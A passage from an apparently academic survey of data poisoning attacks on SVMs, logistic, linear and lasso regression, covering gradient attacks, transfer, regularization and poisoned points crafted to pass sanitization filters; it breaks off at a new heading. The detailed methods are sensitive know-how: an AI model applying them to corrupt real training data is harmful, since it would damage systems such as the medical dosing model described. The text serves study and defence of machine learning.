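The attacker starts by copying a training point from the class under attack and flipping its label. A 7 relabeled as "1", for example, usually lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so it begins as an error support vector with a large dual weight. A point that starts near the boundary of its false class may drift into the reserve group.

From there the attacker alternates between training and gradient steps as before, but every step has the same small length. The loop ends when a step raises the validation loss by less than a set threshold. Retraining takes little computation because an existing method, the incremental SVM, updates the previous solution. Biggio and colleagues kept the step length fixed because the usual method, trying several lengths and keeping the best, requires solving the SVM again for each trial, which takes more computation when the move is large.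 In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) restated the attack with lower and upper limits on every feature.

### Non-linear kernels

Many SVMs separate the classes with a curved boundary by mapping each point into a space with more dimensions and fitting a flat boundary there. The SVM needs only inner products in that space, and a kernel function $K(x_i,x_j)$ computes them directly from the original features.

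This posed a problem for earlier attacks on such models, which constructed the poisoned point in the mapped space. A real attacker has to submit an actual input and has no practical way to turn a mapped point back into one. In Biggio and colleagues' gradient, the poisoned point appears only through the derivatives of the kernel values, so the attacker can take those derivatives with respect to the original features:

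- For the linear kernel, $\partial K_{ic}/\partial x_c=x_i$.
- For the polynomial kernel $(x_i^\top x_c+r)^q$, it is $q(x_i^\top x_c+r)^{q-1}x_i$.
- For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x_i-x_c\|^2}$, it is $2\gamma K_{ic}(x_i-x_c)$.

The rest of the attack stays the same for any differentiable kernel, and the poisoned point remains an ordinary image or feature vector throughout.

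With the linear kernel, the derivative does not depend on $x_c$, so the validation loss changes linearly as the poisoned point moves, as long as no point changes group. The attacker therefore has no reason to stop before reaching a limit on the features. With the RBF kernel, the derivative shrinks towards zero far from the data, so a poisoned point there has almost no effect on predictions near the data.

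### Experiments

Biggio and colleagues first ran the attack in two dimensions, where they could compare its path with the map of the loss they had computed by retraining at every location. The two classes were Gaussian clouds centred at $(-1.5,0)$ and $(1.5,0)$, each with a variance of 0.6 along both axes. The SVM used $C=1$. With the linear kernel, the poisoned point moved to a corner of the permitted square, which ran from $-4$ to $4$ on each axis. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to have the highest classification error in the region.

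The second experiment used three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. A linear SVM with $C=1$ was trained on 100 randomly drawn digits, the attacker optimized on 500 others, and the test set held about 2,000 images for each pair. In the runs the paper shows, a single poisoned point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error was much lower at the first step of each run, when the point's label had been flipped but its pixels had not yet been changed.

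The 2014 chapter explains that these figures are the best of five runs for each pair, each from a different starting point. In a further experiment, Biggio and colleagues added several poisoned points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. Poisoned points then had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. Results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. The single-point result is therefore a favourable case, and the averaged one is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

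One poisoned point among 100 clean ones is a poisoning fraction of 1%. A single point has less effect in a larger dataset because its dual weight is capped at $C=1/(\lambda N)$. It adds at most $C x_c$ to the weight vector, so with the same penalty $\lambda$ and 10,000 digits, its largest possible contribution would be 100 times smaller. The experiment shows that the gradient direction is useful, but it gives little evidence of how much one image could affect a model trained on a large dataset.

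The images also changed visibly. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 grew rounder like an 8, and the 4 gained round noise at its edges that suggested a 0. Koh and Liang later described these changes as obviously distinguishable and contrasted them with their own, which a viewer could not see. Each attack point also began as a digit with a false label. Biggio and colleagues list the assumption that the attacker controls labels as an important practical limitation, because trusted people may do the labelling. For example, a spammer can send any message but cannot decide how the recipients mark it.

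They also left open the problem of turning the optimized features back into a real object. This is simple for images, whose features are the pixels. For spam, the attacker would have to write an email whose processed features match the optimized ones.

### When a point changes group

The derivation holds the three groups fixed, but as the attack point moves, some other point eventually changes group. A small example shows what happens then. The model is $f(x)=wx$, with one feature, no bias and $C=1$. Without a bias, the condition on the sum of the weighted labels disappears. The clean data are two points with label $+1$, at $x=1$ and $x=2$, which give $w=1$ after training. The attacker adds a point with label $-1$ and measures the hinge loss on a test point at $x=1$ with label $+1$.

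| Poisoned feature $x_c$ | Trained $w$ | Test loss | Gradient of test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3.30 | −0.30 | 1.30 | undefined |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.04 |

Between $x_c=0.5$ and $x_c=2.5$, the clean point at 2 lies exactly on the margin, so $2w=1$ and $w$ stays at 0.5. Moving the poisoned point right would lower $w$, but the clean point's dual weight rises to offset this. At $x_c=2.5$ that weight reaches its cap, the clean point becomes an error support vector, and $w$ starts to fall again. The derivative doesn't exist at 0.5, 2.5 and 3.30 because the slope differs on the two sides.

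If an attacker copies the clean point at 2, flips its label and follows the gradient, the copy never moves. But a poisoned point at 3.30 would make the model misclassify both clean points and the test point. The gradient is correct at the starting position but does not show what happens after the clean point leaves the margin.

Biggio and colleagues handled changes of group by taking many tiny steps and retraining after each, so that the next gradient uses the new groups. They left finding the largest step that keeps the groups intact to future work. Small steps work well as long as the gradient is not zero. A flat stretch like this one was unlikely in the digit experiments, because each margin support vector fixes one combination of the parameters, and 101 training points cannot fix all 785 parameters of the linear SVM.

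Another approach is to search over the groups explicitly. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) replaced the victim's training with its optimality conditions, as Mei and Zhu had, and gave every labelled training point two yes-or-no variables that determine its group. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good exact solvers exist. They used it for defence: if the solver finds that no permitted change to the training features can flip a prediction, that prediction is provably safe.

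The replacement preserves the best attack because SVM training is a convex problem in which some point satisfies every inequality constraint strictly. In a model without a bias, for example, every dual weight can be set to $C/2$, which lies strictly between its bounds of 0 and $C$. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same argument for attacks that flip labels.

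The time needed to compute the guarantee depends mainly on the number of binary variables, and Gosch and colleagues used only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class on real datasets. They also replaced the products of dual weights and kernel values with upper and lower bounds. In a comparison with a gradient attack, the resulting guarantees were tight for small changes to the features and looser for large ones.

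### The smoothed hinge loss

The perturbation influence fails on an SVM for a related reason. It divides by the curvature of the training loss, but the hinge loss is linear on both sides of its corner, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. In the example at $x_c=2$, the only curvature comes from the penalty $\tfrac12w^2$ and equals 1. The formula therefore predicts that $w$ falls by 1 for each unit the poisoned point moves. In fact $w$ does not change, because the clean point on the margin keeps it fixed, an effect the formula leaves out.

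Koh and Liang met this problem with a linear SVM that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. They set the derivatives at the corner to zero, and the influence formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing training points. They then kept the trained weights and computed the influence with a smoothed loss instead:

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s,t)=t\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big),\qquad s=y f(x).$$

This function approaches the hinge loss as $t$ goes to zero. Its second derivative is large near the corner, so a point on the margin adds a lot of curvature. With $t=0.001$, the total curvature in the example rises from 1 to about 1,001, and the predicted change in $w$ shrinks from $-1$ to about $-0.001$, close to the true value of zero. With $t=0.1$, the prediction is less accurate, at about $-0.09$, but an attacker who starts at 2 and follows it would move right, towards the damaging positions.

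To check the smoothed version, Koh and Liang took one misclassified test image and the 100 training points with the most influence on it. They removed each point in turn, retrained with the ordinary hinge loss and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted one. The correlation was 0.95 at $t=0.001$ and 0.91 at $t=0.1$, and it got worse when $t$ was too large. They report a similar trend for other test points. The check supports the smoothed curvature, which is also used to calculate the effect of changing a point's features. But because it only removes points, it doesn't directly measure how well the formula predicts the effect of the feature changes made in an attack.

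### Why the two attacks coincide

The equivalence that Koh and Liang claim between their attack and Biggio and colleagues' is easiest to check for a linear SVM without a bias. Let $X_S$ be the matrix whose rows are the margin support vectors. If the poisoned point is an error support vector, solving Biggio and colleagues' system gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}=C\,y_c\Big(I-X_S^\top(X_SX_S^\top)^{-1}X_S\Big).$$

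The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the directions spanned by the margin support vectors and leaves the directions orthogonal to them unchanged. The poisoned point can therefore move the weights only in those orthogonal directions. The example has only one dimension, which the clean point at 2 spans, so the derivative is zero.

The influence formula for the same model is $-H^{-1}$ times the mixed second derivative, with $H$ computed from the smoothed hinge. As $t$ shrinks, each margin support vector adds more curvature in its own direction, so $H^{-1}$ goes to zero along the directions these vectors span, and the same projection remains in the limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) derived this limit in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* to estimate a model's error on each training point as if the model had trained without it. They found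 that, under mild conditions, the points on the corner of the hinge form a separate set as the smoothing vanishes. For a linear SVM, this set enters their formula through the projection above.

The equivalence is therefore exact only in the limit of no smoothing and where no point is about to change group. It also requires features that vary continuously, which excludes word counts.

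## Logistic and linear regression, and what makes a model easy to poison

The logistic regression loss is smooth everywhere, whereas the SVM's loss has a corner. The attacker can therefore differentiate the optimality condition directly, without smoothing the loss or sorting the training points into groups. The resulting formula is short enough to show why some training points affect a model much more than others.

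### The influence formula for logistic regression

Let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The model gives the label $+1$ a probability of $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, so $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ is the probability it gives to the wrong label of a training point $(x,y)$. The loss gradient of that point is $-\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\,y\,x$. Koh and Liang substitute this into the upweighting influence and obtain, for a test point $(x_t,y_t)$,

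$$\mathcal I_{\text{up}}(z)=-\,y_t\,y\;\sigma(-y_t\theta^\top x_t)\;\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\;x_t^\top H^{-1}x .$$

With the penalty included, the Hessian is $H=\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I$.

The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ gives more weight to points with high loss. It is 0.0067 for a point on the correct side with $y\theta^\top x=5$ and 0.9933, about 148 times as large, for a point equally far on the wrong side. An outlier with a false label can therefore outweigh many ordinary points. But the factor never exceeds 1, so a point's gradient can be no longer than its feature vector, and the range of permitted feature values matters a great deal to the attacker.

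The factor $x_t^\top H^{-1}x$ depends on how much the other data vary in the direction of $x$. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features, and the loss has curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Without a penalty, a gradient of the same size moves the second parameter 100 times as far as the first. A penalty with $\lambda=0.09$ raises the curvatures to 1.09 and 0.10, which lowers the ratio to about 11.

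Koh and Liang tested whether both factors are necessary on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, they recomputed the influence of the training images, leaving out one factor at a time. Without the training-loss factor, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to harm, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images, but many of the harmful images were in fact 7s.

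An attacker needs the perturbation influence. With $g$ the gradient of the test loss and $s=H^{-1}g$ as before, differentiating the loss gradient of the point with respect to its features gives

$$\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(z)=\frac1N\Big[\,y\,\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\,s\;-\;\sigma(\theta^\top x)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top x)\,(s^\top x)\,\theta\,\Big].$$

The term in $s$ moves the point so that its effect on the parameters raises the test loss faster. The term in $\theta$ changes how badly the model fits the point. If the point already raises the test loss, this term moves it further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, where its loss and its effect on the parameters are greater. At $y\theta^\top x=-5$ the coefficient of $\theta$ is only $0.0066\,s^\top x$, so a badly misclassified point moves almost straight along $s$ until the attacker retrains or the point reaches a limit on its features.

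### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

Mei and Zhu were among the first to attack logistic regression this way. They replace the victim's training with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that a constrained minimum must satisfy. Training a logistic regression has no constraints, so the conditions require only that the gradient of the training loss is zero. This turns the bilevel problem into a single problem with that equation as a constraint. The attacker solves it with the usual loop of gradient steps and retraining.

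Mei and Zhu tested their attack on logistic regression using Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, each the percentage of a particular word or character. The attacker wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit". To get the target weights, they set that feature to zero in every email and trained a model. The attacker could alter the features of any email, with an "effort" that grew with the square of the change. Their method reached the target weights with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for erasing the word everywhere. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer distinguished the two. In a similar attack on an SVM that rated 1,600 wines, the optimized changes needed an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method.

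Optimization saved the attacker work in both experiments, but the attacker knew the learning algorithm and could edit the whole dataset. Mei and Zhu call the attacker's goals fictitious and the assumption of full knowledge strong.

Their third experiment shows how much the best attack depends on how the size of a change is measured. The data were the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares gives a slope of about $-0.1$ days per year, a warming trend that the attacker wanted to hide by changing the recorded numbers. The slope is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights proportional to the year minus 1950, so the solution has a closed form. If the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, the best attack alters almost every year a little. It adds 0.1 days for each year after 1950 and subtracts 0.1 for each year before,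 so no record changes by more than 5 days. If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, where a change affects the slope most, and it must add about 172 days. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders could use such solutions to decide which data to check first.

### Feature selection

Some linear models also choose which features to use. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalizes the squared weights, which shrinks them without removing any, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked all three in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015). Their attacker maximizes the victim's training objective, including the penalty, on data without the poisoned points.

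The absolute value has a corner at zero, where its slope can be anything between $-1$ and $1$. Xiao and colleagues don't search over these slopes because the optimality condition at the trained weights determines them. They then differentiate the condition as if the slopes stayed constant when the poisoned point moves. This is correct for weights the lasso keeps, but for a weight the lasso has set to zero, a small move normally changes the slope and leaves the weight at zero, so their linear system is only approximate there.

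They tested the attack on malware in PDF files. Each of the 114 features counted how often a keyword occurred in the file, capped at 20 and scaled to between 0 and 1. The victim trained on 300 files, and the test set held 5,000. Adding 75 poisoned files raised the lasso's classification error from 2% to 20%. This is $\epsilon=25\%$ of the clean training set, though the paper gives 20%, the poisoned share of the enlarged training set. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage.

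Much smaller doses of poisoned files affected feature selection. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance (about eight shared features out of 30). Fewer than 16 poisoned files brought the lasso's index close to zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but the index shows only that the old and new selections overlapped about as much as expected by chance, not that an attacker could make the model select a particular set.

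Ridge regression's selection was more stable, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its spreading the weight over more features. They attribute the lasso's weakness to the fact that it reduces error from random variation between samples, whereas an attacker adds systematic error.

The attack worked about equally well when the attacker had only a substitute sample of 300 files from the same source. This does not hold for every feature selection problem. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a problem in which the lasso is, with high probability, safe from an attacker who cannot see the training data but highly vulnerable to one who can. A few poisoned examples can make the lasso select a single "unstable" feature, but the attacker must see the training data to identify that feature.

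### Linear regression with a response the attacker chooses

The response in a regression is a number rather than a class label, so the attacker can optimize it along with the features. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues did this for ordinary least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net.

In logistic regression, a point's pull cannot exceed the length of its feature vector. In linear regression with squared loss, the pull also grows in proportion to the point's error, so an extreme response can make it very large. In the earlier example with clean data $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, a poisoned point at $x=1$ with response $-1$ gives a test loss of 0.056, and changing the response to $-5$ raises it to 0.5. For least squares and ridge regression, the trained parameters are a linear function of each response, so the test loss is convex in the poisoned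 response and the most damaging value always lies at one end of the permitted range.

Jagielski and colleagues scaled all features and responses to between 0 and 1 and limited the attacker to the same range. Their datasets came from health care, loan assessment and real estate. In the case they highlight, the mean squared error after the attack was 155.7 times that of the clean model and 6.83 times that of an attack adapted from Xiao and colleagues. These ratios are hard to interpret without the clean error, which may be tiny. In the medical example, the model predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the attack changed the dose of 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%. For a tenth of those patients, the change was 358.89%.

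They also designed a faster attack that uses only summary statistics of the data and needs little knowledge of the training process, but it was generally less effective than the optimized attack.

Their defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and leaves out the points with the largest errors until the result settles. It kept the mean squared error within 1% of the clean model's. TRIM and the attack both exploit the fact that a point in linear regression gets much of its pull from its error. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, introduced an attack that needs less knowledge and applied it to a medical task. They also evaluated another defence on 26 datasets and found it effective against the earlier attacks and their own. Neither result guarantees protection from an attacker who designs points with small errors.

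### When poisoned points transfer to another model

Xiao's attacker used a substitute sample but still knew the learning algorithm, so its knowledge was only mildly limited. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues study attackers who know the features but neither the training data nor the type of model. These attackers work only with a substitute model and cannot query the victim model.

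A linear approximation shows what such an attack depends on. Let $v$ be the gradient of the real victim's test loss with respect to a poisoned point, and $\hat v$ the same gradient for the substitute. If the attacker moves the point a distance $r$ along $\hat v$, the real test loss rises by about

$$r\,\|v\|\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $v$ and $\hat v$. An attacker with full knowledge has $\varphi=0$. At 60 degrees the attack loses half its effect. The length $\|v\|$ depends only on the victim and is a measure of how easy that model is to poison, whereas the angle depends on how well the substitute matches it.

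Demontis and colleagues add a property of the substitute alone, which is how much its loss surface varies from one training sample to another. A complex model, such as an SVM with an RBF kernel and little regularization, has an irregular surface, so the attacker may end up in a local maximum that exists only for that particular training sample. A simpler model has a smoother surface, and points designed against it tend to work on both simple and complex victims. Complex models are therefore worse substitutes, but they are also easier to attack because they tend to have larger gradients. Demontis and colleagues report that experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces confirm this for both poisoning and evasion. They infer that regularization, which shrinks the gradients, may make a model more robust to both.

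Koh and colleagues tested transfer between linear models on Enron, a dataset of spam and legitimate email. They designed three attacks, one based on influence and two that first choose decoy parameters, against a linear model that minimizes the hinge loss exactly. The victim then trained with the logistic loss instead, or with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent. All three attacks remained effective unless the victim removed points with high loss before training. That filter depends on the trained model, so the attacker has to predict the model well to get past it. Across all their transfer tests, the influence attack was generally the most sensitive to a mismatch between the victim the attacker assumed and the actual one.

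### Does regularization protect a model?

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization generally raised the test error of a poisoned model when the victim filtered out points far from the centre of their class. The influence formula seems to imply the opposite, because a larger $\lambda$ adds curvature in every direction and so reduces how far any one point can move the parameters. Koh and colleagues designed all attacks for $\lambda=0.09$ and varied the victim's $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9. At $\lambda=0.009$ the influence attack produced an error below 10%, although one of the decoy attacks still reached 22%. They conclude that the attacks do not work by exploiting overfitting. A strongly regularized model has less freedom to fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean ones worse.

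The one-parameter example shows both effects. The table compares training without a penalty and with a penalty of $\theta^2$ added to the summed loss. The clean data are again $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and the test point is $(1,1)$.

| Training data | Slope, no penalty | Test loss, no penalty | Slope, with penalty | Test loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.041 |
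| Clean and $(1,-1)$ | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Clean and $(1,-10)$ | −0.833 | 1.681 | −0.625 | 1.320 |

The point $(1,-1)$ moves the slope by 0.333 without the penalty and by 0.214 with it, as the intuition predicts. Yet it adds more to the test loss with the penalty (0.084) than without it (0.056), because the penalty has already moved the slope away from the correct value, 1, to where the test loss is steeper. The gradient with respect to the poisoned feature is nearly the same without the penalty (0.130) as with it (0.125), because the slope responds less but the loss is steeper, and the two effects almost cancel. With $(1,-10)$ the penalty helps, since the poisoned slope is negative and shrinking it towards zero also moves it towards the correct value.

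Whether a fixed penalty helps therefore depends on the attack. A defender who has the clean test point can choose the penalty after seeing its effect. With $(1,-1)$ the best choice is no penalty, while with $(1,-10)$ it is a very large one, which brings the loss down towards 0.5.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano et al., 2023) studies a defender of this kind. The victim learns $\lambda$ on a small trusted validation set, so $\lambda$ changes with the poisoned data. The attacker accounts for this when designing the poisoning points, which gives a bilevel problem with two outer objectives, one for the attacker and one for the defender. In this setting, regularization significantly reduced the effect of indiscriminate attacks without harming the model's performance. Penalties on the squared weights and on the absolute weights both helped, and the squared penalty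 was usually more stable.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in what the defender knows and when the attacker moves. Koh and colleagues' victim has no trusted data and trains with one value of $\lambda$ on points designed for another. The low error at $\lambda=0.009$ may partly reflect this mismatch, and an attacker who expected that value might do more harm. The attacks did more damage at high $\lambda$ despite the same mismatch, though the total test error also includes any error that a heavy penalty adds on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' result depends on the validation set, which lets the defender see when more regularization has stopped helping. A victim that tunes $\lambda$ on data the attacker can poison does not have this protection.

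Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a formula that supports the intuition, but for backdoor attacks. The model is kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can fit curves, and the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisoned points with the same false label to a training set of $n$ points in total. Their effect on the prediction at the trigger is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+k\,m},$$

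where $k$ is the kernel value of a poisoned point with itself. If $\lambda$ is ten times larger, the attacker needs ten times as many copies for the same effect. The derivation assumes that the clean data hardly affect the prediction at the trigger, so there is nothing useful there for the penalty to damage. In an indiscriminate attack the test points are ordinary inputs, where it does cause damage, and the formula therefore leaves Koh and colleagues' finding untouched.

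Granziol also proposes penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and shows that for a linear model this amounts to a larger $\lambda$. The penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely. For an image network trained on data that was 2% poisoned, making the penalty ten times stronger cut the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 7% and the network's accuracy from 81% to 75%.

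## Poisoned points that pass data filters

So far, the only limit on poisoned points has been that they must be valid inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A victim can set a stricter limit with data sanitization, which removes anomalous-looking points from the data before training. This defense assumes that a poisoned point resembling clean data should have little effect on the model, so a harmful one should stand out. Koh and colleagues tested this assumption by designing poisoned points that pass the filters and still harm linear classifiers. The 2018 and 2021 journal versions of their paper differ in a few details.

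### Five filters

The victim first computes a summary $\beta$ of the whole training set, such as the centre (the mean) of each class. A score $s_\beta(x,y)$ then measures how unusual each point is, and the victim discards every point whose score reaches a threshold $\tau_y$. Koh and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of each class goes. The valid inputs that pass form the feasible set:

$$\mathcal F_\beta=\{(x,y):\; x\text{ is a valid input and } s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\}.$$

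The victim cannot tell clean points from poisoned ones and has to compute $\beta$ from both, so the attacker has some influence over the filter itself. Koh and colleagues chose five filters to cover the common approaches, where $\mu_y$ stands for the centre of class $y$:

- The L2 filter scores a point by its distance from the centre of its class, $\|x-\mu_y\|_2$.
- The slab filter counts only displacement along the line between the two class centres, $|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)|$.
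- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and scores each point by its loss under that model.
- The SVD filter, named after the singular value decomposition, finds a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data and scores a point by its distance from that subspace. Koh and colleagues used the smallest subspace that left out less than 5% of the data's total squared length.
- The nearest-neighbour filter scores a point by the distance to its fifth-nearest training point.

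The L2 filter treats all directions alike, so with thousands of features, a point can pass it and still lie far off along the one direction that separates the classes. The slab filter catches such points. The loss filter does something similar for a linear model, but along a direction determined by training. It also resembles TRIM, the regression defence that leaves out the points with the largest errors.

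### Why filters catch ordinary gradient attacks

Following the gradient usually moves a poisoned point far from the clean data. On a linear SVM, the point moves until it reaches the limit on its feature values, as Biggio and colleagues found in two dimensions. The L2 filter easily removes such a point, so the attack has no effect. In the journal version, Koh and colleagues report that common filters defeated every existing attack they tried.

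An attacker might try to avoid the problem by changing only the labels and not the features. Koh and colleagues adapted a published attack of this kind, which picks points with high loss under the clean model and low loss under the poisoned one. They let it use the test set and defended with only the L2 filter. With $\epsilon=3\%$, it raised test error on Enron, a dataset of spam and legitimate email, by 2 percentage points. Their own attacks, which also optimize the features, raised it by 15 to 20 points against stricter filtering.

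### The influence attack

Koh and colleagues' influence attack uses the loop of training and gradient steps described earlier, but the feasible set now includes only points that pass the filters. In the basic version, the attacker copies random clean points that the filter would still accept with the wrong label, then flips the copies' labels. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the points that pass the filter, moves every poisoned point along its gradient, and projects it to the nearest position in the feasible set. The attacker then refits the filter to the clean points and the moved poisoned points.

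Suppose, for example, that the class centres are $(0,0)$ for the label $-1$ and $(4,0)$ for the label $+1$. For a point with label $-1$, the L2 filter requires it to lie within 3 units of $(0,0)$, and the slab filter requires it to be no more than 1 unit from $(0,0)$ along the line between the centres. A gradient step takes a poisoned point to $(3,4)$. The nearest position that passes the L2 filter is $(1.8,2.4)$, but the slab filter rejects it. The nearest position that passes both is $(1,2.83)$, so the projection moves the point there. The point loses most of its displacement towards the other class and keeps most of its displacement at right angles to that direction. Both filters allow convex regions, so the nearest position is always unique and a standard solver can find it.

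The projection covers only the L2 filter, the slab filter and the limits on valid inputs. Both filters depend on the class centres, and a small group of points that must stay near a centre cannot move it much. If 30 poisoned points join a class of 500 clean ones and all lie at the L2 threshold on the same side, the centre shifts by 30/530 of the threshold distance, or less than 6%. The feasible set therefore hardly changes between rounds, and the attack works nearly as well if the attacker fits the filters only once, on clean data. Updating them added a few percentage points of test error on Enron at $\epsilon=3\%$.

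Updating the filter matters more when there is more poisoned data. On handwritten 1s and 7s at $\epsilon=30\%$, the attack raised the test error by 1.1 percentage points with a fixed filter and by 7.5 with an updated one. Koh and colleagues note that an earlier attack, designed to move the class centres until the slab filter stops working, raised the error by 39 points at the same fraction. They suggest that poor tuning or a weakness of gradient methods when the poisoned fraction is high could explain the gap.

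The attacker cannot enforce the loss filter through the projection, because which points pass the filter depends on the model that the victim will train. If the attacker allowed only points with a low loss under the current model, those points could not change the model much. The attacker also assumes that the filters remove no clean points. This simplification favours the defender, since a cleverer attacker might make the filters remove especially useful clean data.

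### Concentrating the attack in two places

The loss, SVD and nearest-neighbour filters are sensitive to small groups of points, and an attacker can exploit this by putting many poisoned points in the same place. In the simplest case, the nearest-neighbour filter, adding six copies of a point gives each copy five neighbours at distance zero, however far the group lies from the rest of the data.

The SVD filter can fail with just two copies of a poisoned point. Suppose that 1,000 clean points lie along a line through the origin and that their squared lengths add up to 1,000. The attacker adds one point 7 units from the origin, at right angles to the line. It contributes 49 to a total of 1,049, or 4.7%, so a subspace consisting of the line alone leaves out less than 5%. The poisoned point then scores 7, and every clean point scores zero. A second copy raises the poisoned share to 98 of 1,098,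 or 8.9%, so the subspace must also include the new direction, and both poisoned points score zero.

The argument that copied points pass the loss filter is less exact. A model that fits one copy of a point fits all of them, which lowers the training loss more than fitting an isolated point. Copies are therefore more likely to end up with a low loss, but Koh and colleagues concede that the attacker cannot guarantee this and relies partly on luck.

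Koh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, scattered poisoned points can do no more harm than concentrated ones. The victim must train a two-class SVM or a logistic regression, the feasible set must stay fixed, and the feasible points of each class must form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. If $m$ poisoned points can make the victim learn some parameters $\hat\theta$, then at most $m$ points in only two places, one for each class, can do the same.

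The proof in Koh and colleagues' journal version starts from the condition for a minimum. It writes the training loss as a sum with a fixed penalty, so that the number of poisoned points does not alter the weight of the penalty. This loss is strictly convex, so the victim learns $\hat\theta$ exactly when

$$\lambda\hat\theta+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla_\theta\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)=0 .$$

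The poisoned points appear only in the last sum, so any other set with the same sum of gradients makes the victim learn the same parameters.

For an SVM, a point that violates the margin has the gradient $-yx$. An attacker can therefore replace several such points labeled $+1$ with copies of their average without changing the sum of the gradients. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and it also violates the margin because its value of $\hat\theta^\top x$ is the average of values below 1. The attacker can drop points with zero loss because their gradient is zero. A point exactly on the margin contributes $-yx$ with a weight between 0 and 1. The same argument holds for the label $-1$, so the attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per label.

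For logistic regression, the attacker must use a weighted average, because the gradient of a point is $-\sigma(-y\hat\theta^\top x)\,y\,x$. Suppose two poisoned points of the same class have $y\hat\theta^\top x$ equal to $-2$ and $2$. Their weights $\sigma(-y\hat\theta^\top x)$ are 0.881 and 0.119, which sum to 1. Their weighted average has $y\hat\theta^\top x=-1.52$ and a weight of 0.821, so the attacker can replace the two points with $1/0.821\approx1.22$ copies of it and keep the same sum of gradients. The number of copies never exceeds the original number of points because the logarithm of $\sigma$ is concave.

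The example also shows why the theorem allows fractional copies. A real attacker has to round them to whole numbers, but this makes little difference with a hundred poisoned points. The result extends to other losses of the form $c(-y\theta^\top x)$, as long as $c$ is convex, increasing and twice differentiable and the ratio $c''/c'$ never increases. For an SVM with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ places are enough, or 90 for the ten digits.

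Real filters only partly meet the conditions. The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters have convex feasible sets. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, but copies of a point pass it anyway. The feasible set changes because the victim refits the filter after the attacker has merged the points, though merging usually makes the filter less likely to remove them. Word counts break the convexity condition because the average of two emails' counts may not be a whole number.

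In the improved attack, the attacker optimizes only two points, one per class, and copies them. At $\epsilon=3\%$ on Enron, this cuts the projections in each round from 124 to two, although the attacker must still train a model and solve for $s$ every round. The attacker divides the copies between the labels in inverse proportion to the class sizes. For example, if 300 of 1,000 clean emails are spam, 21 of the 30 poisoned emails are labeled spam. A victim could delete exact duplicates, so the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies distinct while leaving them close together.

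### Rounding word counts

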